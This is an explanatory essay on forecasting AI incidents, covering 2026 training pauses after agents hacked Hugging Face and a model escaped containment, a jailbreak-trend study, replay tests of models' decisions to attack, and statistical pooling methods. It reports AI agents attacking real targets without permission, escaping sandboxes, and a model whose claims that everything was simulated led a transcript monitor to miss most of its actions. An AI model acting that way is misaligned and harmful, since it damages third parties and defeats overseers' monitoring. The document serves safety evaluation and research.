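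In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. It may not exist if people react only above a threshold. For example, if regulators cut the rate from 8% to 2% whenever the forecast is 6% or more, then any forecast of 6% or more leads to a rate of 2% and any lower forecast leads to 8%, so no forecast is accurate. Even when an accurate forecast exists, an exaggerated one may do more good. In the first example, more runs go wrong after the accurate forecast of 5% than after the exaggerated forecast of 8%.

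The events of 2026 show how much companies can change in response to incidents and warnings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence, itself a kind of forecast, that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

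OpenAI paused training again in September after a model escaped containment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports OpenAI's statement of 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

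Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed on 30 July, and had since resumed them, but it didn't date either step. It had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 30 November the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused this delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

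These pauses reduce exposure. Stopping all runs for two weeks roughly halves the expected number of incidents that month without making any run safer. Monitoring can also reduce exposure. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers, so a fixed budget would pay for about 17% fewer of them.

The conditions changed too. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly, and Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that each challenge has a solution and to tell the model plainly what it must not touch. A July forecast for "cybersecurity tests with live internet access" would therefore cover fewer tests by October, and those tests would be quite different from the ones in July.

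Meanwhile, companies looked harder for incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic had not noticed one of its own incidents for about three months. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Precautions can also add to the count, as with the entry in the OECD's monitor headed *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026).

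After a year with few incidents, a forecaster needs evidence that people heeded her warning. Monitoring logs should contain blocked attempts if the danger was real and the new barriers are working, but few attempts if she was wrong. Retraining can remove the attempts too, so testers should also run the old model in isolation under the old conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% in OpenAI's simulation suggests that the danger was real, and Astra's zero suggests that its training reduced the danger.

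A forecaster also can't assume that people will react to warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a break-in that happened despite such signs. Companies' promises are also an uncertain guide to what they will do. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

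### Jailbreaks before and after an update

Cebrian and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of one such intervention, a June 2023 update by OpenAI that made it harder to jailbreak ChatGPT, or get around its safeguards. They used a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They projected the rise in prompts before the update forward and compared it with what happened next. The projected number kept rising, while the actual number fell.

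This shows that the trend changed around the time of the update, but not how much of the change the update caused, because there was no control group. The number of prompts might have fallen anyway if the novelty had worn off, if students were on holiday, or if people had moved to private forums that the collection didn't cover. The projection could also easily be wrong, since it extrapolates from about six months of growth in a new hobby.

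Prompts for another chatbot that had no update could serve as a control. Suppose ChatGPT prompts fell from 100 a month to 60, while prompts for the other chatbot fell from 50 to 45. Without the update, the same 10% fall would have left 90 ChatGPT prompts, so the update would account for a drop of 30 rather than 40. But if frustrated users switched to the other chatbot, that would raise its numbers, and the comparison would exaggerate the update's effect.

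The number of prompts also doesn't measure how many jailbreaks succeeded. If an update blocks the old prompts, people may give up or write many new ones. The comparison is decent evidence that a company's intervention can interrupt a trend, but weak evidence of how much harm the update prevented.

Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how reporting and risk might affect each other. They assumed that people report more when a supervisor deals with their reports, and that risks become rarer when the supervisor acts on them. If the supervisor puts the most serious reports first, experts have more incentive to report, while the security problems they warn about become less common. Reports can then rise because supervision is working. The simulation shows only where these assumed reactions would lead.

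### The extrapolator's circle

Even if nobody reacts to a forecast, forecasters have to justify applying old results to new systems. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this difficulty the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To apply a causal claim from one population to another, we need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if we already knew that much about the second population, we would hardly need the results from the first.

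Steel's answer is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where the two populations are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. To find out which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers need only compare how the liver processes the poison in each of the three species. Humans are more like rats in this respect.

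Testers can do something similar with AI models. In a typical break-in during a hacking test, the agent gets stuck, finds a way out, decides whether the target is allowed, and attacks. A new model on the same network has the same way out, so the likely difference is in its decision. Anthropic tested this by replaying transcripts of its incidents up to a decision point and letting different models take the next step. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never declined on the transcript of an unreleased research model, so comparing the models at only one decision point could have been very misleading.

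Models can also do the same thing for different reasons. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added evidence that the company was real, the share of replays in which the model acted against it fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access cut the share to 23%. Mythos 5 instead kept concluding that it was in a simulation. The banner's success with Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence that it would work on Mythos 5.

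Steel's method reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because it works only if researchers can observe the stage that matters. In Anthropic's simulated hacking challenge, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The crucial question is what they would do on a real network, and nobody can safely test that by letting them attack one.

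Nancy Cartwright adds that a cause usually needs supporting factors to produce its effect. Smaller classes improved pupils' results in a trial in Tennessee. California then cut class sizes across the state, but it didn't have enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and evaluators found little clear benefit.

A monitor also depends on supporting factors to work. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. The monitor read the models' reasoning, and Mythos 5's repeated claims that everything was simulated made its actions look permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions too. Testing the monitor only on Opus 4.7 would not have revealed that its success depended on the model's reasoning not being misleading.

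### Partial remedies

Forecasters can give a separate forecast for each policy, such as "8% of runs if internet access stays open, 2% if a monitor ends any run that leaves the permitted systems". If a company reacts to the first forecast by adding the monitor, the second forecast applies. But companies often change several policies at once. OpenAI changed its isolation, monitoring and training within a few weeks, so a forecast about isolation alone wouldn't have matched what it did.

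An expiry date prevents people from relying on an old estimate. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Forecasts should also expire early if something important changes, such as the model, the monitor or the law.

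The most direct remedy is to measure the rate again for each new model. This works well for common failures, since 150 runs are enough to estimate a rate of 33% to within about eight points. Rare failures require many more runs. Even 3,000 runs without a failure rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Pooling uses results from older models when a new model has few of its own. Suppose several older models failed in 120 of 600 runs, or 20%, and their underlying failure rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A new model fails in one of its first 20 runs, or 5%, but 20 runs aren't much evidence. Adding all the runs together gives 121 failures in 620 runs, or 19.5%, so the new model's results barely affect the estimate.

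Partial pooling falls between these estimates. It treats the new model's rate as a draw from the same distribution as the older ones. If this is a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions, with mean m and variance v, the older models count as much as

m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 0.2 × 0.8/0.01 − 1 = 15 runs

of the new one. At a rate of 20%, those 15 runs contain three failures. Adding the new model's one failure in 20 runs gives 4/35, or 11.4%.

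| Results for the new model | Its own rate | All runs added together | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs yet | None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 failure in 20 runs | 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 10 failures in 200 runs | 5% | 16.3% | 6.0% |

The older data provide a starting point, but the new model's own results soon outweigh them. The less the older models differed, the longer this takes. If their standard deviation had been four points instead of ten, the older data would have counted as 99 runs, and the estimate after one failure in 20 would have been 17.5%.

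Anthropic's models differed from one another far more than those in the example. The seven models before Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. By the same formula, the results from all seven give only about as much information about the new model as three runs of it would. Their average happens to match Mythos 5.1's rate of 33% almost exactly, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

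Pooling results from earlier models can improve some forecasts and worsen others. If a forecaster had predicted each model's rate from the average of all earlier models instead of the latest one, her mean error would have fallen from 23 points to 15 on harmful actions but risen from 19 to 23 on sandbox escapes. The rate of sandbox escapes was falling, so the average tended to be too high. A forecaster could add a trend to the calculation, but with eight models it is hard to tell a trend from chance variation.

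### Failures of a new kind

All these remedies work only for failures that someone has already identified. A forecast for each policy estimates the rate of a defined event, and renewing the forecast or repeating the test doesn't change the definition. Pooling data across models helps only if older models had the chance to fail in the same way and their tests would have detected it.

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict its 2026 incidents. The company had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and had no permitted solution. It has now added such tests, along with a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight released models carried out that attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The test is useful, but Anthropic could design it only because the real attack had already happened.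 The company expects that other gaps remain and that future incidents may have different causes.

Categories can also hide a new kind of failure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification based on the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories lets editors describe the new failures, but the old and new counts are then no longer comparable.

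The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next incident will involve a kind of failure not seen before. It divides the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 12 kinds have occurred once among 200 incidents, the chance is roughly 6%. This assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, but a new model or a new use of AI can change the mix. Even if the 6% is right, a developer can't use it to work out which safeguard to build or how much harm the new failure will do.
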